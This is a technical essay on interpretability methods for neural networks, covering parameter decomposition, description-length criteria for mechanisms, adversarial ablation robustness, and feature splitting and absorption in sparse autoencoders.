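The adversary provides a harder test. For evaluation, it starts afresh on each batch of text and takes optimisation steps to find a damaging combination. The damage is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

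| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, using natural logarithms and measuring from the original model's probabilities. At 160 steps, the adversary causes a larger divergence than that, using only subcomponents that the decomposition marks as unnecessary. So the decomposition is moderately robust against a weak adversary but doesn't meet the condition as stated.

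### Why the developers don't want complete robustness

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness is too much to ask, which would mean these results are not a plain failure. Their reason is superposition, in which a network has more circuits than neurons and each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output. This noise is normally harmless because it is as often positive as negative, so most of it cancels.

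An adversary can prevent the small contributions of inactive circuits from cancelling. If 10,000 inactive circuits each add +0.001 or −0.001 to the output at random, the total will usually be around 0.1 in size. An adversary that removes the negative contributions and keeps the 5,000 or so positive ones gets a total of about 5. To protect against this, a decomposition would have to mark all the inactive circuits as important, so it would no longer be a short description of what the network is doing.

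Their compromise for evaluation is to make the adversary use the same set of strengths on every text in a batch. A combination that exploits the noise on one text is unlikely to work on the others, so the adversary has to find faults that affect many inputs. They also suggest considering which ablations people would want to perform in practice. Someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology, and would want the model to still behave normally on other subjects. This edit is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input.

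This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the condition less exact. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that inactive circuits are slightly involved in the output, so leaving them out gives a description that is only mostly faithful. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and they expect that a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs. The divergence of 25.3 could therefore come from harmless noise, mistakes in the decomposition, or both, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Noise peculiar to single texts seems unlikely to explain all of the divergence, since the evaluation shares its choices across 128 texts.

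The test may also be too strict because the adversary can remove only part of a mechanism. If a mechanism consists of two rank-one pieces, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, even though a researcher would only want to remove both together. The method can't take this into account because it groups subcomponents into components only after training. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters much in practice.

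### Does it matter where training writes?

The parameter-space thesis rests on several premises, some with much stronger evidence than others. Nobody disputes that training changes the parameters, but this doesn't imply that the parts of the trained network are vectors that add up to the whole. Similarly, a compiled program is a single string of bits that contains all of the program's functions, but nobody would look for those functions by writing the string as a sum of other strings.

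Training also starts from random weights, so strictly speaking it produces only the difference between the final weights and the initial ones. Parameter decomposition divides up the final weights.

Another difficulty is that different parameter vectors can implement the same algorithm. In the two-neuron network, doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes the parameter vector from (1, −1, 2, 1, 2, 1) to (2, −2, 2, 1, 1, 1). The output is still the same on every input, and it would be odd to say that the network now works differently. Braun and colleagues want their approach to ignore any parameter change that doesn't change the algorithm. They acknowledge that it doesn't yet do so for changes that mix layers.

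So the argument from training is a good reason to try looking in parameter space, but it can't settle whether the mechanisms are there. The ablation test doesn't depend on that argument, because a set of components passes or fails regardless of how the weights came about.

### Is the network modular?

A method can only decompose a network into mostly idle parts if the network has such parts. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that networks do, at least in the weak sense that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They reason that no method could divide a network without any modularity into separate functional units.

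Their results give the assumption some support, since 2% of the subcomponents were enough for a loss of 2.94. The method rewards sparse use, so some sparsity is expected, but sparse use could have ruined the output. A comparison with a network of random weights, like the one Heap and colleagues made for sparse autoencoders, would show how much of the sparsity comes from what the model has learned.

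Some parts of the model aren't modular in this sense. Two subcomponents in the second attention layer, which together make the model attend to recent tokens, are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. A network may well have a few mechanisms that it uses all the time, so this isn't an objection to the method. But knowing which parts are idle is less useful when such mechanisms carry out more of the computation.

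### Do mechanisms add up?

Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors, so parameter faithfulness alone does not show whether mechanisms add. The substantive assumption is that each mechanism corresponds to a fixed vector, and that shrinking this vector towards zero removes the mechanism while leaving the others intact.

When a network's weights are split into components that sum to the original weights, the components' separate outputs need not sum to the network's output. For example, a two-layer linear network with weights 2 and 3 computes 6x. If we split its parameter vector (2, 3) into (1, 1) and (1, 2), the components compute x and 2x when run separately, which add up to only 3x. The other 3x comes from multiplying each component's first-layer weight by the other component's second-layer weight. Nonlinear functions such as the ReLU allow more complicated interactions, because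 two components that feed the same neuron can both affect whether it is active.

The definition lets components that are necessary on an input interact in any way, and requires only that the unnecessary ones not interfere. But the purpose of decomposing the network was to study components in isolation, and interactions limit how much one can learn that way. Bushnaq and colleagues leave most of this problem to future work. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions may be simpler than in the worst case. They speculate that this is because ablating so many subcomponents would be hard if many of them interacted, but they describe the evidence as far from definitive.

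The ablation test also assumes that zero is the right baseline for removing a mechanism. In one case study by Bushnaq and colleagues, the 2026 model predicts a closing bracket, and removing a single subcomponent from the last attention layer essentially destroys the prediction. They think this subcomponent probably sets the typical size of the activations and doesn't do anything sophisticated. Later parts of the network rely on it, so the test correctly counts it as necessary, but that doesn't make it a step in closing brackets.

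The best evidence that mechanisms add comes from toy models. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), and found components that each computed one function. They then removed random halves of the components while keeping those for the active inputs. This usually changed the output only slightly, but sometimes the error was much larger because some components also carried part of a second function. The June 2025 method no longer had this problem. Linear addition therefore works well in small networks that learn many separate functions, where one would most expect it to. For language models, the evidence is the 2026 decomposition, which had mixed results against the adversary.

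### Is there only one right set?

The conditions don't guarantee one correct list of mechanisms, although the thesis refers to "the network's mechanisms" as if there were one. The conditions also trade off against each other, so someone has to decide how much each one matters, and a different choice can lead to a different list.

In the network with 100 functions, for example, the neurons feed into an output matrix. The January 2025 method divided this matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function, while the June 2025 method found one component of rank 50, which the network uses on every input. The first result implies that the network has a separate output mechanism for each function, and the second implies that all the functions share one.

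Bushnaq and colleagues believe the June result is correct, and blame the earlier one on a poor choice of how many components to keep. They have some good reasons, including that the new decomposition matches the original network's weights more closely. But the June method also has a setting, for how strongly it penalises causal importance. When they set it too high, the large component broke up again into about one piece per function. The reconstruction also got worse, which was a sign that something was wrong. Even though this was a toy model and the researchers had designed its task themselves, they had been unsure beforehand what the right answer for this matrix was.

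Some of the ambiguity is harmless. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the toy model of superposition, their method split it into two rank-one pieces. Many other pairs would have worked equally well, since the pieces only have to add up to the identity matrix and the network uses both on nearly every input. Grouping the two pieces into one component removes the ambiguity, but only if the grouping is itself unambiguous. The 2026 method for grouping has a setting that trades the number of components against their complexity, and its developers say they didn't tune this setting carefully.

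Bushnaq and colleagues regard components that meet all the conditions as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. If several decompositions pass the ablation test about equally well, the choice between them depends on what counts as the simplest description of the network.

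## Mechanisms as the shortest description of what the network uses

Braun and colleagues take their measure of simplicity from statistics. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed to have generated them. He proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description, which determines both how many parameters the model has and what their values are. This is the minimum description length principle, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states as a general rule that the best explanation of a set of data is its shortest description.

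*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) divides a description into the bits for the theory and the bits for the data once the theory is known. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Writing out every toss takes 1,000 bits. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits, and a code designed for a coin with that bias then needs about 469 bits for the tosses, for a total of about 479. A "theory" that lists every toss leaves nothing else to describe, but it takes 1,000 bits to state. Choosing the shortest total description therefore protects against overfitting only if the theory's length counts, which Roos's *Minimum Description Length Principle* makes part of the definition.

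### Activations, parameters or computation

To apply the principle to a neural network, we must first decide what to describe. Sparse autoencoders describe activations by listing which latents are active and how strongly. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) therefore treats them as lossy compression.

Sparsity and description length can rank autoencoders differently, because a sparser autoencoder can give a longer description. Storing the activations of a 512-neuron layer at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bits. Suppose one autoencoder for this layer has 131,072 latents, of which 32 are active on a typical input. Identifying each active latent takes 17 bits and recording its strength takes 16, so the description takes 1,056 bits. Another autoencoder has only 512 latents, of which 40 are active. Identifying each active latent now takes 9 bits, so the description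 takes 1,000 bits.

The description also includes the dictionary, which we only have to send once. The larger dictionary here takes about 1.07 billion bits, or about 0.13 bits per vector when spread over the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used.

Braun and colleagues instead describe the parameters that the network needs on each input. They think it reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the set of components that makes this description shortest on average over the training data. A neuron-by-neuron account would be perfectly accurate, but they consider it longer than necessary.

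### The cost of a component

Suppose a decomposition has C components, each a rank-one matrix, and we want to record how much each one matters on a given input, to a precision of α bits. Recording a number for every component takes Cα bits. If only a few components are active, meaning that they matter on that input, listing just those takes fewer bits. Each entry needs log₂ C bits for the component's index and α bits for its number. With C = 1,024 and α = 16, the full record takes 16,384 bits. The list takes 26 bits per active component, so it is shorter whenever 630 or fewer are active.

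Some components have a higher rank. Braun and colleagues treat a component of rank two as two rank-one parts that share an index, so it costs one index and two α-bit numbers. If r_c is the rank of component c, summed over all the weight matrices it spans, the description length for an input x is

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α r_c), summed over the components active on x,

which is the same as

L(x) = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components).

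The first term measures minimality, since it is small when the network needs few components. The second measures simplicity, since it is small when those components have low rank. Merging two components can reduce the first term but increase the second, because using the merged component means using both parts even when the network needs only one.

For two rank-one parts, with C = 1,024 and α = 16, the costs in bits are as follows.

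| Which parts the network needs | Kept apart | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 52 | 42 |
| Only one | 26 | 42 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Merging saves 10 bits when the network needs both parts and wastes 16 when it needs only one. Let q be the share of inputs that need both, out of all the inputs that need at least one. Merging pays if 10q > 16(1 − q), or q > 16/26, which is about 62%. For other values of C and α, the threshold is α/(α + log₂ C). (Merging also reduces C by one, which makes almost no difference here.)

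For example, suppose the network needs each of two parts on 100 inputs and needs both together on 77 of them, so it needs at least one part on 123 inputs. Describing the parts separately takes 200 × 26 = 5,200 bits, and describing them merged takes 123 × 42 = 5,166 bits, so they count as one mechanism. If the overlap were 75 inputs, the merged description would take 5,250 bits, and the parts would count as two mechanisms.

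The training procedure does not compute these bits, because gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, whereas ranks and numbers of components change in jumps. Instead of rank, Braun and colleagues penalised the singular values of each component, which are the strengths of the pieces that singular value decomposition splits it into, usually after raising them to the power 0.9. Singular values of 2 and 0 then give a penalty of 1.87, while 1 and 1 give 2, so the lower-rank matrix is penalised less. They also replaced the two bit counts per component with weights that they tuned separately for each toy model. The weight on simplicity ranged from 0.7 to 20, and they report that such weights significantly affected the results.

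### α as the resolution of the description

With 1,024 components, the threshold for merging rises from about 9% at α = 1 to 62% at α = 16 and 91% at α = 100. Braun and colleagues therefore regard α as setting the resolution of the decomposition.

At α = 0, extra rank adds nothing to the description length, so the shortest description merges everything into a single component, the network's original parameter vector. Its index takes no bits, because log₂ 1 = 0. As α goes to infinity, the threshold approaches 100%, and in the limit every component has rank one. But two parts that the network always uses together still merge at any finite α, because sharing an index saves log₂ C bits and the merged component never includes an unused part. A rotation, for instance, can therefore count as one mechanism even though its rank is at least two.

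The meaning of α is less clear. In the 2025 derivation, it is the precision of a score for how much a component matters. Bushnaq and colleagues use almost the same formula to group subcomponents after training, but they explain it by imagining descriptions sent to two kinds of recipient. One receives the whole dictionary of components in advance, so the description of each input needs only indices. The other receives the description of a single input with no dictionary, so that description must include the matrices themselves. Here α determines how much the length of the second recipient's description counts.

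Taken literally, the two explanations give very different values for α. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix consists of 1,536 numbers, which take 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. An index into the 9,972 subcomponents of the 2026 decomposition takes 13.3 bits. If α were 24,576, two subcomponents would merge only if the network needed both on over 99.9% of the inputs where it needs either, compared with about 55% if α were 16.

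Bushnaq and colleagues leave α as a free setting. Their procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It picks each merge at random, mostly from the best five or so, which makes it less likely to get stuck with a poor grouping. Once only one group remains, they go back to the point where merging stopped making the description shorter.

### A lookup table can be shorter

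Neither version of the formula includes the length of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the dictionary only has to be described once, so its length becomes negligible for a large enough dataset. This is correct for a dictionary of fixed size, but not for one that grows with the data.

The lookup table from the previous section has an invented component for every input. With a billion inputs, indexing one takes about 30 bits. If each component has rank one in each of 24 weight matrices and α is 16, describing an input takes 30 + 24 × 16 = 414 bits. The 2026 decomposition takes about 6,000 bits at the same α, because it needs about 205 subcomponents at a typical position. By this measure, the lookup table would be a much better explanation, even though we learn nothing from it about the network's computation.

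In the coin example, the length of the theory ruled out a list of all the tosses. Here, we have to rule out the lookup table by requiring that the unneeded components can be ablated in any combination. The definition therefore makes sense only if it means the shortest description that passes this ablation test.

### Rank depends on the layers

The formula also uses rank to measure simplicity, and a matrix's rank depends on how the network is divided into layers. Take a network in which each layer adds its output to a running vector, as the layers of a language model do. Suppose it has to read the vector's component along v and write twice that amount along u, where u is at right angles to v. One layer can do this with the rank-one matrix 2uvᵀ. Two layers can also do it with uvᵀ each, because what the first layer writes doesn't affect what the second layer reads. The result is the same on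 every input, but the total rank rises from 1 to 2, and the description length at α = 16 and C = 1,024 rises from 26 bits to 42.

This is why the 2025 method is still sensitive to changes that mix layers. Braun and colleagues tentatively suggest replacing rank with a variant of the local learning coefficient, a quantity from statistical learning theory that measures roughly how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

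The problem may have affected one of their experiments. They built a network by hand to add up as many as four wave-like functions, each with its own on/off input and ten neurons scattered over the layers. In the run they chose to show, the method found roughly one component per function, but for two functions, the output weights in one layer ended up in the wrong components. They suggest that the simplicity penalty may have been too large for these components because they had weights in a layer on their own. But the method was also very hard to train on this network, which may be the explanation instead.

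### Sixty-four circuits in eight matrices

A rank-one matrix can also do several unrelated jobs. If two rank-one matrices write to the same direction u, their sum also has rank one, since uvᵀ + uwᵀ = u(v + w)ᵀ. The same is true if they read the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction that relies on this, called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of only 21 neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that start from or end at the same neurons. The circuits in a group add up to another rank-one matrix, so eight matrices are enough for all 64 circuits.

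The network needs a group's matrix exactly when it needs one of the circuits in the group. Each input therefore needs one rank-one component whether the decomposition has 64 separate circuits or eight groups, so a penalty on importance alone is the same for both. The 2025 formula favors the groups, because an index takes six bits for 64 components and three bits for eight. With α = 16, the description shrinks from 22 bits to 19. Minimizing description length therefore combines eight circuits with separate jobs into one component.

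Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads and the other when they pointed strongly the opposite way.

Their 2026 method therefore penalises subcomponents for being important too often. For a batch of text with N token positions, let s_c be the sum of |g_c|ᵖ over all positions, where g_c is the causal importance of subcomponent c. For small p, this is close to the number of positions where the network needs the subcomponent. The penalty is

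(1/N) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c), summed over all subcomponents.

Suppose each of the 64 circuits is active once in a batch. Without the factor 1/N, the total penalty for the separate circuits is 64 × log₂ 2 = 64. The eight groups are each active eight times, so their total is 8 × 8 × log₂ 9, or about 203. Keeping the circuits separate now gives the lower penalty.

The difference is much smaller for parts that the network uses often. A subcomponent that it needs 1,000 times has a penalty of about 9,970. Splitting it into two, each needed on a different 500 of those occasions, reduces the total to about 8,970. But if the network needs both halves on all 1,000 occasions, splitting doubles the penalty, which discourages breaking up a mechanism whose parts always work together.

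The theoretical argument for this penalty also concerns description length. A computer stores each component with a limited number of bits, and each extra bit halves the rounding error. Suppose an error of size δ causes damage proportional to δᵏ each time the network uses the component, and only then. If the network uses the component n times and it is stored with b bits, the total damage is proportional to n × 2^(−kb). Keeping this below a fixed limit requires b to grow as (1/k) log₂ n. With k = 2, a component used four times as often requires one more bit. Counting these bits each time the network uses the component gives a total that grows like n log₂ n.

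This argument assumes that rounding errors are equally harmful in every component. It also depends on the choice of code. An efficient code gives common items short names, as Morse code does with the letter E. Naming a frequent component should therefore take fewer bits, which works against the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

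### Parameters as a proxy for the computation

These description lengths all measure the parameters, but researchers ultimately want to understand the computation, the nonlinear steps that lead from input to output. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that a short description of the parameters is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

Suppose an input needs two rank-one components. If they feed separate neurons, we can explain each one separately. If they feed the same neuron, whether one has any effect may depend on the other, so we have to explain them together. The formula gives a description length of 52 bits in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and they consider finding one an open problem.

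*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring understanding by the length of proofs. As Braun and colleagues summarise it, the more an explanation shortens proofs about a network's behaviour, the more understanding it provides.

We could prove that the two-neuron network introduced at the beginning never gives a negative output when both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99 by running it on all 10,000 pairs of inputs. A much shorter proof is that a ReLU never returns a negative number and both output weights are positive. The second proof is short because it uses a fact about how the network computes its output.

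Proof length has some advantages over the parameter formula. A proof must handle the nonlinear functions, so it comes closer to describing the computation. A false account of the network also can't support a valid proof, so this approach needs no separate test to exclude invented components.

However, a proof's length depends on the claim being proved. The short proof above doesn't use the weight matrix W, so someone could fully understand it without knowing what either neuron responds to. The proof also doesn't divide the network into parts, which is the purpose of parameter decomposition.

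Superposition is another difficulty, because proofs have to cover the worst case. In the earlier example of 10,000 inactive circuits, the noise usually adds up to around 0.1, but a proof that bounds each contribution separately has to allow for a total of 10. So a description that leaves out these circuits may be good enough for most purposes but useless for a proof.

### The network's own mechanisms or a convenient summary?

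Which description is shortest depends on how descriptions are encoded. Rissanen's *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling* defines complexity relative to a chosen class of models, as the fewest binary digits needed to encode the data with the help of that class. For a neural network, researchers have to choose how to count rank, how to encode indices and what value to give α.

Bushnaq and colleagues base the choice of α on what helps people. They want short descriptions of single inputs because they expect longer ones to be harder to understand, and they want the same components to recur on many inputs because this makes explanations easier to combine. These aims are sensible for a summary, but they reflect the needs of the people studying the network rather than properties of the network.

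The result also depends on the data. Suppose the network needs two parts together on 70% of the relevant inputs in one collection of text and on 50% in another. With the 62% threshold, they count as one mechanism for the first collection and two for the second, even though the weights are the same. Apollo Research made a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders, whose latents can change with the data even when the network doesn't. The problem is milder here, because the data change how the parts are grouped, while the ablation test still constrains the parts themselves. Arguably, the training data are the right choice, since the network learned its mechanisms from them.

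If there were a single shortest description and the method reliably found it, repeated runs should agree. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their method by decomposing the same language model with different random seeds. They matched each direction in one run with the most similar direction in another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared between runs | Average similarity |
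|---|---|
| Directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |

Before training, the read and written directions had a similarity of only 0.13, and whole subcomponents 0.01, so the runs find some of the same structure. But they are far from agreeing, and transcoders trained on activations, the usual method, agree much better. Agreement doesn't prove that a method is right, since it could make the same mistake every time. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter, and think there may be a range of equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. Braun and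 colleagues were similarly cautious in 2025, writing only about what their approach could recover if networks do have a unique set.

Sometimes an apparent ambiguity comes from the method rather than the network. In the toy network with 100 functions, the June 2025 method split a large component when the penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappears if training no longer allows slightly negative ablation masks.

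Calling whatever has the shortest description "the network's own mechanisms" therefore claims too much, at least in language models. But a decomposition that passes the ablation test is more than a convenient summary, because a convenient summary can fail that test. Whether a grouping belongs to the network or to the person describing it depends on how much it changes with α. With 1,024 components, two parts that the network needs together 99% of the time merge at any α below 990, while two that it needs together 1% of the time stay separate at any α above about 0.1. Almost any reasonable α therefore gives the same answer for these pairs. For pairs in between, such as those needed together about half the time, the number of mechanisms depends on which α someone chooses.

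## Feature splitting and the definition of a feature

The units that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on how many latents it is given. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, each active in only some of the contexts where the original was. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dictionary with several latents for the apostrophe, each active in different contexts.

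Splitting is welcome if the network itself makes these finer distinctions, as it may with apostrophes. But some splits look arbitrary. When GPT-2 small completes sentences about two named people, it tracks a simple fact about the position of the names. An autoencoder spread this fact over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme.

An autoencoder can split a feature even when the data contains no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and others used points from two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so the data had only two underlying features, one for each cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two, unless the sparsity penalty was very strong. So an autoencoder may split a feature simply because this lowers its loss.

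### Feature absorption

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a related problem called feature absorption. A latent appears to represent a general property but fails to activate on some inputs that have it, because a narrower latent activates instead.

Their example comes from a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent activates on words that start with S, and it matches a simple classifier trained to detect them fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But it does not activate on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word does. Removing the "short" latent lowers the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent changes this score by as much as 0.5. The effect disappears if the part of the "short" latent that points in the classifier's "starts with S" direction is taken out before the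 latent is removed. So the latent for "short" also carries the information that the word starts with S.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a represents "starts with S" and b represents "is the word 'short'". The activation vector is a + b for "short" and a for other words that start with S. If each direction has its own latent, both latents are active at strength 1 on "short", so the penalty is 2λ.

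Now suppose the S latent reads a − δb and the "short" latent writes b + δa, for some δ between 0 and 1. On "short", their strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is still exactly a + b. The penalty is (2 − δ)λ, which is lowest at δ = 1, where the S latent is inactive on "short". Training therefore favours a latent for "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

Absorption is easy to miss because the S latent's strongest activations are all still on S words. Chanin and colleagues measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. These figures depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only the first letters of words.

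### Do dictionaries reach stable units?

If larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones, a small dictionary would already contain all the information in a larger one. Leask and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, tested this by moving latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Adding latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one reduced the reconstruction error by about 10%, so the larger dictionary contained some information that the smaller one lacked.

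They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. Its 2,304 latents explained about 55% of the variance in those directions, with about four active per direction. Many of the original latents therefore look like combinations of simpler parts. But this test used only the dictionary's directions, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the same parts.

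Agreement between training runs varies widely. Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between large dictionaries, while Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072. Small dictionaries may well be more stable, though the two studies also used different models and matching rules.

Work from 2026 suggests that groups of latents are more stable than individual ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and although they change from run to run, as a group they occupy much the same low-dimensional subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found better agreement within the curved sets of activations that represent particular concepts than across the dictionary as a whole. A single latent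 may therefore be the wrong unit to look for, even when a dictionary has found something real.

### A layer that applies a linear map

Braun and colleagues argue that decomposing parameters avoids feature splitting. They imagine a layer that applies the same d-dimensional linear map to every input. They claim that a transcoder for this layer would keep benefiting from narrower latents, while parameter components would not.

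The simplest interesting case is a layer that copies a two-dimensional input. Four transcoder latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can represent any input. An input of length one that points halfway between two of them activates both at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41λ. With eight evenly spaced latents, the largest penalty for an input of length one is 1.08λ, and with 16 it is 1.02λ. Each doubling lowers the largest penalty, though by less than the one before. The transcoder can therefore keep splitting features, even though the layer does the same thing to every input.

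For parameter components, Braun and colleagues expect the best solution to be a single component of rank d. They argue that adding narrower components would stop the components from summing to the layer's weights.

But requiring the components to add up to the layer's matrix doesn't by itself prevent splitting, because another component can cancel any excess. For example, four directions in the plane, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, can each have a component vvᵀ, which perfectly copies inputs along its direction v. These four add up to twice the layer's matrix, so a fifth component equal to minus the layer's matrix restores the correct sum. Any input along one of the four directions then needs only one rank-one component, which makes this a small version of the lookup table from earlier sections. At α = 16, the description length falls from 32 bits with the single rank-two component to about 18.

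The requirement that unneeded components can be ablated in any combination rules this out. On the input (1, 0), the 0° component gives the right output by itself, so the others count as unneeded, and leaving them on should not change the output. But leaving the 45° component on adds (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that splitting in general has this problem, because leaving the extra components on makes the output too large and turns it in the wrong direction.

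### The capacity test

Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed the method, also tested this by decomposing their small language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many subcomponents as in their main run. The number of "alive" subcomponents, meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. That was around a third of the available subcomponents at the smallest size and about 4% at the largest. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

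This is good evidence that spare capacity alone doesn't make the method split its units. The published comparison covers only one language model, though Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in toy models and a smaller language model. Shi and colleagues note that no third party has audited the method.

The earlier figure of 9,972 subcomponents uses a different criterion, an average causal importance above one in a million. No importance exceeds 1, so each of these subcomponents must have an importance above zero at least once per million tokens. The count of 6,500 to 7,000 is nevertheless lower, so it presumably excludes very small importances or part of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the average as a measure because subcomponents often have tiny importances that mean nothing.

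A steady count of necessary subcomponents doesn't show that the method has found everything. On their own, they miss a good deal of what the model learned, and reconstruction stayed about the same as capacity grew, so adding subcomponents evidently wasn't enough to recover what was missing.

Splitting also may not account for all the growth in the transcoders, since Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders pick up some new information. The number of latents a dictionary uses depends on the training procedure too. In very large autoencoders, up to 90% of the latents can go unused, but one training recipe reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents.

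Bushnaq and colleagues therefore looked for splitting more directly by counting how many units in a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one. They treated two units as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. For the per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the latents in the smaller dictionary had more than one match, compared with only 2.7% of the subcomponents for parameter decomposition.

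The figure for transcoders is strong evidence of splitting. The low figure for parameter decomposition is harder to interpret, because its runs resemble each other only weakly. If two runs find mostly different directions, few subcomponents will have even one match. The method uses a stable number of subcomponents across runs, but not necessarily the same ones.

### Defining a feature by its mechanism

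It is hard to say whether a dictionary has split a feature without first saying what a feature is. Braun and colleagues consider three earlier definitions and find problems with each:

- A feature is any function of the input. By this definition, "cat or car" is as much a feature as "cat".
- A feature is a property that people can interpret. This excludes any concept that people don't yet understand.
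- A feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This defines the features of one network in terms of another, and it may exclude features with several dimensions, such as a circle that represents the days of the week.

They propose instead that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat" and "car" are then separate features if the network has separate mechanisms for them. "Cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. The definition doesn't depend on human concepts, and it excludes structure in the activations that the network never uses.

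This improves on the earlier definitions, but the difficulty is now in identifying mechanisms. The 2025 formula for description length would fail the "cat or car" test in some cases, because it merges unrelated circuits that share a direction, as in ping pong superposition.

It is also unclear what it means to activate a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues measure a subcomponent's causal importance, which depends on whether the output needs it. They also measure how strongly a subcomponent uvᵀ responds to the vector x that enters its matrix, calculated as ‖u‖(v · x). These measures can disagree. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's piece of W responds to the input (1, 2) but isn't needed for that input. Whether (1, 2) has the corresponding feature therefore depends on the measure used.

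Some mechanisms don't correspond to any distinctive property of the input. The two subcomponents that make the small language model attend to recent tokens are causally important on nearly every token, so the property that activates them is barely more specific than being a token. Braun and colleagues accept that components are better understood as steps in an algorithm than as representations of properties. Their definition therefore works best for mechanisms that the network uses selectively.

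### Einstein and the physics direction

Braun and colleagues also use mechanisms to explain feature geometry, or how the directions of different features relate. In one autoencoder, the latent for Einstein has a similar direction to the latents for physics, Germany and famous people. A list of latents doesn't explain this similarity. Braun and colleagues contend that the Einstein latent points partly in the physics direction because the network applies its physics mechanisms to activations along that direction.

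This hypothesis is reasonable because a weight matrix responds to a vector according to its direction, so Einstein and quantum mechanics can activate the same mechanism only if their vectors have something in common. But an autoencoder could also produce this geometry by combining features. If Einstein's activation vector is the sum of parts for physics, Germany and fame, a single latent for the whole sum will resemble all three. This explains the resemblance, but not why the network represents Einstein as such a sum.

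A good test would be to find components that read the physics direction, remove them, and check whether the model stops associating both Einstein and other physicists with physics. In the closest experiment so far, Christensen and Smith (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025) applied the June 2025 method to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found two subcomponents in the first MLP that were active on parts of Bryant's name. Suppressing these subcomponents' directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict "basketball".

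This shows that a few directions in the weights can connect a name to a sport. However, Christensen and Smith looked for subcomponents unique to each sentence, so their experiment couldn't reveal a basketball mechanism that many players share. The claim about Einstein depends on a shared mechanism of that kind.

### Replies from the activation side

Researchers who work with activations have tried to fix splitting and absorption by changing how they train dictionaries. Matryoshka autoencoders contain several nested dictionaries. The smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activations alone, and so does each larger group that includes it. The early latents therefore have to cover the exceptions that later, more specialised latents would otherwise handle.

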